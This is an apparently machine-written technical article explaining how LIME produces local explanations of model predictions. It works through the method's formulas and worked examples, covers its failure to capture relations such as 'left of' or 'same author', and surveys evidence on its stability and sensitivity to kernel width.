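# LIME and the limits of non-relational explanations

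## Local explanations and relational data

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME switches parts of an input off, records how the model's output changes and fits a small weighted linear model to the results. The user gets a short list of parts, such as words of a text or patches of an image, each with a weight. The list can show that two parts mattered, but it has no entry for the relation between them. In many kinds of data, the outcome depends on such relations, for example which object is to the left of another or which reviews come from the same author.

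### One prediction at a time

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, usually by computing a probability for each class. For example, a spam filter computes the probability that a message is spam, and a diagnostic model computes the probability of flu from a patient's symptoms. A person can understand some classifiers by reading them directly, such as a decision tree with five branches. Nobody can understand a random forest of a thousand trees or a neural network with millions of weights that way, even with access to all the code and numbers.

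People often call such models black boxes because they are hard to read. In work on LIME, the term has a slightly different sense and refers to a model that the explainer can query for outputs but whose inner workings it does not use. The five-branch tree is also a black box in this sense if the explainer only feeds it inputs and collects the outputs.

Someone who has to act on a prediction may want it explained. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about the patient and the disease. A single explanation may also reveal a fault in the whole model that its accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily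 with the correct answer in both the training and validation data. A model that relies on the number will score well on such data and fail on new patients. This fault is hard to detect from the predictions alone, but easy to see in an explanation that lists "patient ID" near the top.

Explanations like these are local, meaning that each accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. The two can differ, since a feature that matters a great deal overall may play no part in a given case, and vice versa. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the black box does. A local explanation needs fidelity only near its one input, which often makes the task feasible. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. No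 short set of rules could cover an entire vocabulary with all its negations, but it is easy to explain why "This is not bad." counts as positive. They concede that two local explanations of the same model may be inconsistent, because a flexible model can use a feature differently in different contexts.

Explainers also differ in what they need from the model. A model-specific method uses the model's internals, such as the coefficients of a linear model or the gradients of a neural network (the rates at which its output changes with its inputs). A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model that accepts the altered inputs. This condition is easy to meet when the altered input is a sentence with a missing word, but it takes more thought with linked records because the explainer may have to alter the links as well.

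Ribeiro and colleagues argue for the model-agnostic approach largely on practical grounds. A team can replace its model without teaching users a new kind of explanation, and can compare two models with completely different internal workings. The explanation can also use words even when the model uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. But they acknowledge that a black box may be unacceptable, or even illegal, where law or ethics requires an exact explanation.

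### Explaining by removal

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that LIME and 25 other methods all simulate the removal of a feature, then score the feature by the effect. They trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike in all but one circumstance.

Removal-based explainers differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the results as scores. On images, LIME makes altered copies, called perturbations, by replacing patches with a default value. It records the black-box model's prediction for each copy and fits a simple additive model, called a surrogate, to those predictions.

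*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the other widely used member of the family. To score a feature, SHAP measures how much the model's output changes when that feature is added to each subset of the other features. The score is a weighted average of these changes. The weights come from the Shapley value, a formula in cooperative game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members.

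Lundberg and Lee also pointed out that LIME and SHAP state their explanations in the same form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₙz′ₙ

Each z′ on the right is 1 if a particular human-readable part of the input is present and 0 if it is absent. This coding is called the interpretable representation. Each φ is the weight of one part, φ₀ is a constant, and the sum g approximates the output of the black box.

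Each term after the constant in a LIME explanation contains exactly one part of the input. When Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why a neural network classified the sentence "This is not bad." as positive, "not" and "bad" each received positive weight, although only the two words together were responsible for the verdict. An English speaker corrects for this without noticing, but a chemist who found positive weights on two atoms of an unfamiliar molecule could not tell from the weights whether each atom matters alone or only in combination with the other.

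### Independent rows and linked data

The standard setting for these methods is a table with one row per case and one column per feature, such as a thousand patients with age, temperature and a dozen symptoms. Statisticians assume that such rows are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same source. After training, the model's prediction for a patient depends only on that patient's row. Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh (2020), in *RelEx*, observe that nearly all explanation techniques make the i.i.d. assumption.

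Much data contains links that matter, sometimes within a single input. In a photograph, the objects are related by their positions, and in a molecule, the atoms are joined by bonds. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, and they differ only in how those atoms are bonded.

With online reviews, the links are between records. Two reviews may share an author or concern the same restaurant. *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (2014), a survey, describes a fraud detector that scores reviews, reviewers and stores in terms of one another. A store's reliability depends on how trustworthy its reviewers are, and a reviewer's trustworthiness depends on how honest their reviews are. A review's honesty depends on the store's reliability and on the other people who reviewed the same store. A single row is not enough to compute any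 of these scores. In *Fine-Grained Explanations using Markov Logic*, Al Farabi, Sarkhel and colleagues treat relational data as a single interconnected example. Then it is not obvious what the "input" of one prediction is, or where an explainer should start removing parts of it.

In business data, the links may disappear before the data reaches a model. Companies keep records in several tables and join them by keys, identifiers that appear in more than one table. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a loan model that draws on a table of applicants and a table of transactions. Applicant a27 has three transactions, of 43, 59 and 17. A database query adds them up and writes the total, 119, into one row beside the applicant's age, life stage and employment. The model learns from rows like this one, and the person who has to explain a27's rejection typically receives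 nothing else. The resulting table looks like any table of independent rows, but its columns still depend on each other in ways that the original database could have revealed.

A relational model's prediction for one item depends on that item's links to other items. Graph neural networks are relational because they compute a representation of each node in a network from those of its neighbours. Markov logic networks, which Al Farabi and colleagues study, are also relational and are built from weighted logical formulas. An image classifier that recognises an arrangement of objects is not relational in this sense if it handles each image separately, but it may still have learned a relation within the image. An explainer can therefore miss a relation even when its assumption that inputs are independent is sound.

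### From a sentence to a rule

First-order logic provides a way to write relations down. Take the sentence "People tend to vote for the candidate their spouse votes for", which corresponds to an example from Zhang and colleagues. It involves two relations, and a predicate names each of them: Spouse, which takes two people, and Votes, which takes a person and a candidate. A predicate applied to named objects, as in Spouse(Alice, Bob), is a ground atom, and it is either true or false. To speak of people in general one needs variables, letters that can stand for any object. The sentence then becomes a first-order rule:

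Spouse(B, A) ∧ Votes(A, C) → Votes(B, C)

The sign ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "then", so the rule is that if B is the spouse of A and A votes for C, then B votes for C. Substituting Alice for B, Bob for A and Carol for C turns the rule into a claim about three specific people. Some couples disagree, so Zhang and colleagues give the rule a weight, a number that makes it a statement about how spouses tend to vote.

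*Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), an introduction to the field that learns logical rules from examples, writes variables with an initial capital and names with an initial lowercase letter, so lego_builder(A) contains a variable and lego_builder(alice) is ground. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) uses the same convention in a family example: X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. Z appears in the conditions but not in the conclusion, so a table with one row per grandparent and grandchild, and columns only for their own attributes, would have no place for Z.

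A rule of this kind can be the right explanation of a single case. In *Interpretable Explanations for Probabilistic Inference in Markov Logic*, Al Farabi, Sarkhel and colleagues imagine a model with one formula by which smokers have asthma and another by which friends of smokers have it. Smoking usually explains a person's asthma well. But Alice has asthma and does not smoke, while many of her friends do, so the formula about friends is the better explanation in her case. An explainer that uses only Alice's own attributes could not give that explanation.

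*Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (2018) adapts LIME's task to relational data. The explainer starts with a relational instance, background knowledge and a set of features defined by that knowledge. It then looks for a clause, in effect one if-then rule, that explains why the instance has its class. As in LIME, the aim is to explain a single classification, but here the explanation is written in logic.

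### A green block and a suspect review

*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (2019) describes an artificial world for testing explanations of relations. A program draws 32-by-32-pixel images with a red background and places small cyan, green or blue squares on an eight-by-eight grid. The possible relations between the squares are left_of, right_of, top_of, bottom_of, on and under. Suppose a classifier has learned the class "a green block is left of a blue block" and assigns an image to it. The advantage of an artificial world is that the designer knows the correct reason for this classification in advance.

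A good explanation of this prediction would be left_of(green, blue), where the two names stand for the two blocks in the picture. Its general form is that an image belongs to the class if it contains a green X and a blue Y, with X to the left of Y. "There is a green block and there is a blue block" would be a poor explanation because it would still be true if the blocks swapped places, even though the image would no longer belong to the class.

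The other case comes from the Yelp reviews that Al Farabi and colleagues used to test their method. Their model predicts whether Yelp's own filter would hide a review as spam, and it combines the words of the review with knowledge about links. One formula says that spammers and genuine reviewers tend to give the same restaurant opposite ratings. Another says that if one review by a person is spam, a second review by that person is likely to be spam too. With a predicate SameAuthor, the second formula reads:

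SameAuthor(R, S) ∧ Spam(S) → Spam(R)

Suppose a review, r1, praises the food and the friendly staff in ordinary terms. The model classifies it as spam, partly because of its wording and partly because its author also wrote r2, another spam review. A good explanation would include the words' contribution and the facts SameAuthor(r1, r2) and Spam(r2), which a moderator could check by looking up r2. A list of weighted words might be accurate about the wording, but it would leave out r2, and the moderator would find little wrong in the text of r1 alone.

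Fraud detection has used links of this kind before. *Opinion Fraud Detection in Online Reviews by Network Effects* presents FraudEagle, a system that finds fake reviews through the network of reviewers and products, at a time when the vast majority of methods relied on text or behaviour. The labels in such data should be treated with some caution. In a Yelp collection described in ODDS's *Dataset Information*, 13.22% of the reviews are labelled "fake" because Yelp's filter removed them, and 23.91% of the users are labelled "spammers" because they wrote at least one such review. The filter is imperfect, so a model trained on these labels learns to imitate Yelp's judgement. A good explanation of the model accounts for that imitation, whether or not the reviewer was honest.

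The image contains everything needed to classify it, because the pixels show both the blocks and their positions. The text of r1 does not contain r2, so an explainer that works on that text alone cannot switch r2 off. In both cases the user may get a list of weighted parts that doesn't mention the link between them. Al Farabi and colleagues call LIME a non-relational explainer because it scores the separate features of one item and has no terms for relations. To produce its list, such an explainer divides the input into parts, alters them, queries the black box and condenses the outputs into weights. The remaining questions are which of these steps loses "left of" or "same author", and whether a different explainer can restore it.

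## How LIME builds an explanation

### Two descriptions of one input

LIME describes the same input in two ways. The black box receives only the first, x, a list of d numbers such as pixel values or word embeddings. The second, x′, is the interpretable representation, which the user can read without looking at x. Here, x′ is a list of d′ ones and zeros, with one position for each distinct word in a text or each superpixel in an image. A superpixel is a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.

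Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of x as the solution of a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f is the black box, reduced to one number per input. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one class. If there are several classes, LIME explains each of them separately.
- G is a family of models simple enough to show to a person, such as linear models or small decision trees, and g is one member of that family. It takes a list of d′ ones and zeros and returns a number.
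- πₓ is the proximity kernel, which gives more weight to inputs close to x.
- L is the loss, a measure of how badly g matches f in the neighbourhood that πₓ defines.
- Ω(g) is the complexity of g, for example the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.
- "argmin" means the g for which the sum in brackets is smallest, and ξ(x) is the name for that g, the explanation.

A longer explanation can usually match f more closely, so lowering the loss tends to make the explanation more complex. In their companion paper, Ribeiro and colleagues note that Ω can be a soft penalty, which rises gradually with length, or a hard limit, which is infinite above some threshold. The general formula leaves the choice of Ω, G and L open. The version people normally call "LIME" uses linear models for G, a weighted squared error for L and a hard limit for Ω.

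### From perturbations to weights

LIME estimates the loss from samples. To make one perturbation, it picks a random number, keeps that many of the parts in x′ and switches the rest off. The result is a new list of ones and zeros, z′. Every number of parts is equally likely, so a text of 100 different words yields copies with 10 words about as often as copies with 50. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its variants, describes a different scheme for images, in which each patch is switched on or off independently. If both states are equally likely, an image with 100 patches will nearly always keep between 35 and 65 of them.

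The black box cannot take z′ as input, so LIME converts it back into a real input, z. Knab and colleagues write this step as z = h(x, z′), where h keeps each part coded 1 and replaces each part coded 0. For the three-word review "amazing friendly staff", the code (0, 1, 1) becomes "friendly staff", which any text classifier will accept. LIME then queries the black box with z and records f(z). It repeats the whole procedure N times.

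The number of queries largely determines the running time. With N = 5,000, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for one prediction of Google's Inception image network. The size of the training data made no difference.

Each perturbation then gets a weight from the kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

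D is a distance and σ is the width of the kernel. The original input has distance 0 and weight 1. The weight falls to 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at 2σ, so a small σ confines the fit to close copies. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. If LIME keeps m of the d′ words and codes them as ones and zeros, the distance is 1 − √(m/d′), regardless of which words it keeps. A copy with 81 of 100 words is at distance 0.1, and one with 25 is at 0.5.

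The loss adds up the squared errors of the surrogate over the set Z of all perturbations, each multiplied by its kernel weight:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this formula, the black box f takes the altered text or image as input, while the surrogate g takes only the ones and zeros. A change from x to z can therefore affect g's output only if the ones and zeros encode it.

Finally, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation's length by setting Ω(g) to zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and to infinity if it has more. Finding the best g under this limit would mean comparing every possible set of K features, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words out of 100. They therefore use an approximation they call K-Lasso. Lasso is regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. A large enough penalty forces every weight to zero, and as the penalty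 shrinks, features enter the model one after another. K-Lasso uses this sequence to select K features. It then discards the Lasso weights, which the penalty has pulled towards zero, and fits new weights for the chosen features by least squares.

The LIME software package does this differently, and its documentation describes Lasso selection as only an option. By default, the package adds features one at a time if K is 6 or less. For a larger K, it fits all the features at once and keeps the K features whose weight, multiplied by the feature's value in the original input, is largest in absolute value. For the final fit it uses ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and so shrinks them without removing any. The package also returns R², the share of the variation in the black box's answers that the surrogate reproduces, where 1 means a perfect match on the perturbations.

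### Reading the weights

The weight of a word is the surrogate's estimate of how much the output would fall if the word were removed. A negative weight means that the output would rise, so the word counts as evidence against the class. The blog post *LIME* gives an example from a random forest that sorts newsgroup messages into "atheism" and "Christianity". The forest gave one message a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP", both from the message header, had weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the forest's actual prediction for the shortened message was close to that.

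*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that when the black box is linear, the default text version gives each word a weight approximately equal to its coefficient in the black box multiplied by its TF-IDF value, a score that rises with the word's frequency in the text and falls with the number of documents that contain it. The weights therefore differ from the black box's own coefficients, and a word with a large coefficient can get a small weight because it is common across documents. The paper also proves that the explanations are linear in f. If a black box averages the outputs of two models, each word's weight is the average of its weights for the two models separately. These results leave out the selection of K features, which can break this linearity by choosing different words for different models.

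### A worked example

The three-word review is small enough to do everything by hand. Let a, b and c be 1 if "amazing", "friendly" and "staff" are present, and suppose that the black box computes the probability of spam as

f = 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b + 0c

LIME has no access to this formula and can only collect the model's outputs. Three words give eight perturbations, counting the original. The table also gives each perturbation's kernel weight, computed with σ = 1 from the Euclidean distance between its code and the original's. The squared distance is the number of deleted words.

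| Text sent to the black box | a, b, c | f | Kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazing friendly staff | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| amazing friendly | 1, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| amazing staff | 1, 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| friendly staff | 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| amazing | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| friendly | 0, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| staff | 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| (empty text) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

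The surrogate has the form g = φ₀ + φ₁a + φ₂b + φ₃c, and LIME chooses the four coefficients to minimise the weighted squared error. Setting them to 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0 makes g equal to f in every row, so the total error is zero. A sum of squares with positive weights cannot be negative, so this is a best fit.

This is also the only fit with a total of zero, since any such fit must match all eight rows. The empty text gives 0.1, so φ₀ must be 0.1. "Amazing" alone gives 0.6, so φ₁ must be 0.5. In the same way, "friendly" alone fixes φ₂ at 0.3 and "staff" alone fixes φ₃ at 0. The argument only requires the kernel weights to be positive, so any other positive weights would lead to the same answer.

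LIME recovers f here because the family of surrogates contains it. When some linear model matches the black box everywhere, it fits every row without error, so the kernel's weights don't affect the result. They start to matter when g can't match every row.

For example, with a limit of K = 1, the surrogate can keep only "amazing". The best fit with the kernel weights from the table is then roughly 0.32 + 0.5a, which gives 0.82 for the full review instead of 0.9. With equal weights for all eight rows, the fit would be 0.25 + 0.5a, which gives 0.75. The kernel improves the match at the original input because it gives more weight to the copies that still contain "friendly".

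The exact recovery also depends on including the constant φ₀ and having no penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues write their surrogate without a constant, although the package fits one. Without a constant, and with equal weights on the eight rows, the best fit has word weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.05, so "staff" gets some credit for output that no word caused. With the constant included, a ridge penalty of 1 on eight equally weighted rows would shrink the weights to 0.33 for "amazing" and 0.20 for "friendly". If each row occurs 625 times, for 5,000 perturbations in all, the shrinkage falls below a tenth of a percent.

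### Text, images and tables

The steps up to the fit are the same for every kind of data, except for how a part is switched off. For text, the package by default deletes every occurrence of a word at once. The LIME documentation recommends a different setting if the classifier uses word order. With that setting, the package treats each position as a separate part, so "good" can matter the first time it appears but not the second, and replaces each switched-off word with a placeholder. An update listed in LIME's *Releases* lets users choose the placeholder.

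For images, Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the patches that were off. They explained Inception's top three classes for a photograph that includes an acoustic guitar: "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). They fitted a separate surrogate for each class with K = 10 and displayed only the patches with positive weight. The patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar, so the mistake is understandable.

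To switch off a patch, the released package fills it with its average colour by default. This suits photographs, where averaging removes texture and edges. It would fail on the artificial block images described earlier, because a patch that coincides with a plain green square would be filled with the same green and nothing would change. An explainer for such images needs a fixed replacement colour, such as the red of the background. For images, the package also uses cosine distance, whereas the 2016 paper suggests Euclidean distance, and it makes 1,000 perturbations by default, compared with 5,000 for text and tables.

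Tables raise a harder problem, since most models need a value in every column and will not accept a row with a gap. The 2016 paper illustrates explanations with a flu patient's symptoms but gives the details of the method only for text and images. The tabular version comes from the software, and the code in *lime tabular* shows what it does by default:

1. It cuts each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the cases. A column of categories, such as a patient's blood group, keeps its categories.
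2. For each perturbation, it draws one bin or category per column at random. The probability of each is its share of the training data, and the draws for different columns are independent.
3. It codes the column as 1 if the draw matches the bin or category of the case to be explained, and as 0 otherwise.
4. It turns each drawn bin back into a number inside that bin and sends the completed row to the black box. Since a change that LIME's release notes record, this number comes from a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin.

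Suppose a patient has a temperature of 39.2 and the top bin starts at 37.8. A perturbation with a temperature of 40.1 gets a 1 in that column, and one with 36.5 gets a 0. Every row has a temperature, so a 1 means "in the same range" and a 0 means "in some other range". If the explanation lists "temperature above 37.8" with a weight of 0.2, that weight is relative to the temperatures that other patients typically have.

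In the published algorithm, every perturbation is the original input with some parts missing. In the table version, each numerical column lands in the patient's own bin only about a quarter of the time, so a typical perturbation is closer to a random new patient, possibly with a combination of values that no real patient has. Only the kernel then makes the explanation local.

With the default settings, the kernel does little to make the explanation local. The code takes the square root of the formula in the paper and sets σ to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. If k of p columns differ from the original, the weight is exp(−8k/(9p)). A perturbed row that matches the patient in every range has a weight of 1, one that differs in three quarters of the columns has 0.51, and one that differs in all of them still has 0.41. A smaller σ makes the explanation more local, but then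 fewer perturbations carry most of the weight, and the result depends more on which ones happen to be drawn.

In the code, the tabular explainer draws numerical values from a normal distribution only if the user turns the bins off. The setting that centres this distribution on the case to be explained also applies only then. The documentation can mislead on this point, because its description of the explainer mentions the normal distribution. With the bins off, the surrogate works with the numerical values themselves, so its weights for those columns no longer measure the effect of a switch between 1 and 0.

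### Choosing explanations to show

To judge the whole model, a person has to look at several explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues call the number a person is willing to read the budget, B. Their selection method, SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick"), is designed to choose a small set of explanations that covers the important features without repetition.

SP-LIME first explains every candidate input and puts the results into a table W, with one row per input and one column per feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute weight of feature j in explanation i. For text, the importance of a feature is the square root of its column total:

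Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set of explanations is the sum of Iⱼ over all features that appear in at least one of them. A feature counts once, however often it appears, so a second explanation with the same features adds no coverage.

Suppose a model classifies four reviews as spam, and every word listed in their explanations has a weight of 1. The explanations of reviews A and B both list "amazing" and "friendly", C's lists "amazing" and "deal", and D's lists "refund" and "click". "Amazing" occurs in three explanations, so its importance is √3, or 1.73. "Friendly" has an importance of 1.41, and the other words have 1 each. With a budget of two explanations, SP-LIME starts with A, which ties with B for the highest coverage at 3.15, compared with 2.73 for C and 2 for D. After that, B would add 0, C would add 1 for "deal", and D would add 2, so SP-LIME picks D, although none of its words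 appears in any other explanation. A moderator who reads A and D learns about two separate patterns in the model's behavior, whereas A and B would have shown only one.

Finding the best possible set is computationally hard (NP-hard), so at each step SP-LIME adds the explanation that increases coverage most, as in the example. Coverage is submodular, meaning that the amount an explanation would add never increases as the set grows. This guarantees that the step-by-step procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

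The method needs columns that mean the same thing in every row. Words meet this requirement, but image patches don't, because the third patch of one photograph has nothing to do with the third patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that images would need features comparable across pictures, such as colour histograms, and leave the problem open. In the companion paper, they doubt that the method extends easily to ordinary tables, where every row has a value in every column. The package can still run the method on a table. By default, the package explains 1,000 randomly chosen rows and returns five explanations.

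### Two caveats from the authors

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two weaknesses in their own design. The first concerns the interpretable representation. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", the presence or absence of patches cannot explain the prediction, because the sepia tone belongs to the whole picture and x′ has no entry for it. A good fit would not reveal this problem. If the probability of "retro" falls steadily as LIME greys out more of the picture, a linear surrogate can match the black box closely, with an R² near 1, by giving each patch a small positive weight, and the user would see a list of patches that doesn't mention colour.

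The second weakness is that LIME uses linear models. If the black box is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, whatever kernel LIME uses and however many samples it draws. LIME can warn the user of this by measuring how well the surrogate matches the black box on the perturbations and reporting the result. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the same measurement could help choose between families of surrogates, such as linear models and decision trees, for a given dataset and classifier. They left that to future work because linear explanations had worked well for the black boxes they tried.

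## How reliable LIME is on ordinary features

### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models they could inspect directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and let each model use at most ten words per review. They then used LIME, with 15,000 perturbations, to select ten words per review. On average, these included more than 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler greedy procedure, which removes the most influential words one at a time, did much worse on the decision trees because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

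This test counts a word as found if it appears in the list, whatever its weight or sign. It therefore supports LIME's choice of words but not the weights and signs it gives them, and only for models that use very few words.

For a test with people, Ribeiro and colleagues again used the newsgroup messages on atheism and Christianity, which contain accidental clues to their class. The word "Posting", for example, appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The researchers trained one classifier on the raw messages and another on a copy with many such clues removed by hand. The raw classifier was more accurate on held-out newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%), so anyone choosing by the usual accuracy score would have deployed it, but it was less accurate on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

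The participants came from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and were not experts in machine learning. They saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for at most six messages, with up to six words per explanation, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. Each version of the test had 100 participants. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier, and they did better with LIME than with the greedy procedure. They also did better when SP-LIME chose the messages than when they were chosen at random. But the greedy explanations worked well too, so the results are partly due to the data, because a list with "Posting" near the top looks wrong to almost anybody, whichever method produced it.

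Other recruits improved the worse classifier by marking words in its explanations that seemed irrelevant. Ten people made the first round of deletions, and after two more rounds the researchers had 250 retrained classifiers. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average. The classifiers became more accurate on the web pages, which none of the participants had seen.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the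 classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

The researchers deliberately built this classifier with one fault to see whether people would notice it, and the fault was easy to see once an explanation highlighted patches of snow. They describe no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. They acknowledge that the sample was small.

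In all these tasks, people looked for a fault they could recognise on sight. None of the 2016 experiments asked them to predict what a model would do with a new input, which is harder. Later user studies of LIME variants are difficult to combine. Knab and colleagues report that sample sizes differ and that some studies let participants work with the explanations, while others only ask them to choose the best one.

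### Different weights for the same input

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different weights. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) call this the most frequent criticism of the method. They note that with few perturbations or a narrow kernel, a feature's weight may even be positive in one run and negative in the next.

The black box normally gives the same output for the same input, so the randomness comes entirely from the choice of perturbations. This choice doesn't matter if the surrogate can match the black box exactly, as it could for the three-word review in the previous section. Otherwise, each new set of perturbations produces different errors and so a slightly different fit. This variation shrinks with the square root of the number of perturbations, so halving it takes about four times as many queries.

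Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary when the same case is explained repeatedly. They used eight standard datasets, with a neural network as the black box, and compared the lists of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional. LIME with a linear surrogate scored 0.98 or more on all eight.

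Large weights dominate cosine similarity, so these scores contradict the criticism less than they seem to. The lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the second feature has changed sign. The scores are good evidence that the strongest features stay the same from run to run, but much weaker evidence about features further down the list.

Reliability also depends on whether an explanation survives a tiny change to the input. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ABLE* with 18 models, training three types of neural network on each of six datasets. They explained 100 test cases per dataset, added a little noise to each case and explained it again. Then they compared the five most important features before and after, dividing the number of features that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in at least one. LIME averaged 0.878 and scored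 a perfect 1 on four of the 18 models. Its lowest score was 0.311, for a network that predicts the type of forest cover on a piece of land. Two lists of five score 0.43 if they share three features and 0.25 if they share two, so LIME typically replaced about half of its list for this network. Some of these changes may be correct, since a black box can behave differently at two neighbouring points.

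### The width of the neighbourhood

LIME's weights also depend on the kernel width σ. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed LIME mathematically for linear black boxes. According to *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026), they found that LIME's weights are, as a user would hope, proportional to the model's partial derivatives (the rates at which its output changes with each feature). But they also found that an important feature's weight can vanish when the user changes one of LIME's settings.

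A curved function shows most easily how a weight can depend on a setting. Let the black box have a single numerical input x and compute

f(x) = 2x³ − 3x

Suppose the case to be explained is x = 0, where f falls at a rate of 3. LIME draws perturbations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and weights them with the package's kernel, exp(−x²/2σ²). The product of these two bell curves is another bell curve, with variance s² = σ²/(1 + σ²). The slope of the best-fitting line is then 6s² − 3, with the following results:

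| Kernel width σ | Weight of x |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2.65 |
| 0.75 (the package's default for one column) | −0.84 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.8 |

All four lines are correct solutions to the fitting problem, and more perturbations would not change them. Depending on the setting, a user who sees only one line would conclude that x lowers the output, raises it or has no effect.

Amoukou and Brunel found the same problem on real data. They trained a random forest on 80% of a German credit dataset, which has 1,000 cases and 20 features. They then explained the remaining cases using the median distance between cases as the kernel width, a common rule of thumb, and again using half that width. Halving the width reversed the sign of 20% of the weights. Nobody knows the true local weights in such data, so the comparison cannot show which width is better.

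The package's default width is not necessarily the right one. Stadler and colleagues believe it was simply the value that worked best in the developers' experiments. In their example of a curve with one input, they consider even 0.5 too wide and a value near 0.25 reasonable. They add that one value may not suit a whole model, because a function can be nearly straight in one region and sharply curved in another.

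A small σ can greatly reduce precision. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each perturbation. It is roughly the number of equally weighted perturbations that would give the same precision. With ten numerical columns, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and 5,000 perturbations drawn around the case from a normal distribution, the effective sample size is about 4,460 at the default σ of 2.37, about 1,190 at a σ of 1, and only 30 at a σ of 0.5. Thirty points are very few for estimating ten coefficients and a constant, so a properly local explanation may vary a lot from run to run.

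### Perturbations unlike any real case

LIME's table version draws each column independently, so some perturbed rows describe impossible cases. Suppose that a table of tumours has columns for radius, perimeter and area, and that each tumour falls into the same quarter of the range on all three. In LIME's perturbed rows, the perimeter falls into the same quarter as the radius only one time in four, and so does the area, so only one row in 16 describes a possible tumour.

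The black box still returns a number for each of the other 15 rows, but nothing in its training data determined what those numbers should be. The surrogate has to fit them too, so they affect its weights. Texts with missing words and photographs with grey patches can cause the same problem. Since a program can often tell perturbed inputs from real ones, someone could build a model that treats the two differently and so misleads any explainer that relies on perturbations.

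CALIME is a LIME variant designed to avoid impossible rows. It estimates causal relationships between the columns from a reference dataset and draws perturbations that respect them. Khadka and colleagues included CALIME in their comparison, which used R² to measure how well each method's surrogate matched the black box. CALIME averaged 0.612 and ordinary LIME 0.502. It scored higher than LIME on all nine models trained on the breast cancer, mushroom and forest cover data, but on none of the nine trained on the credit, income and car data.

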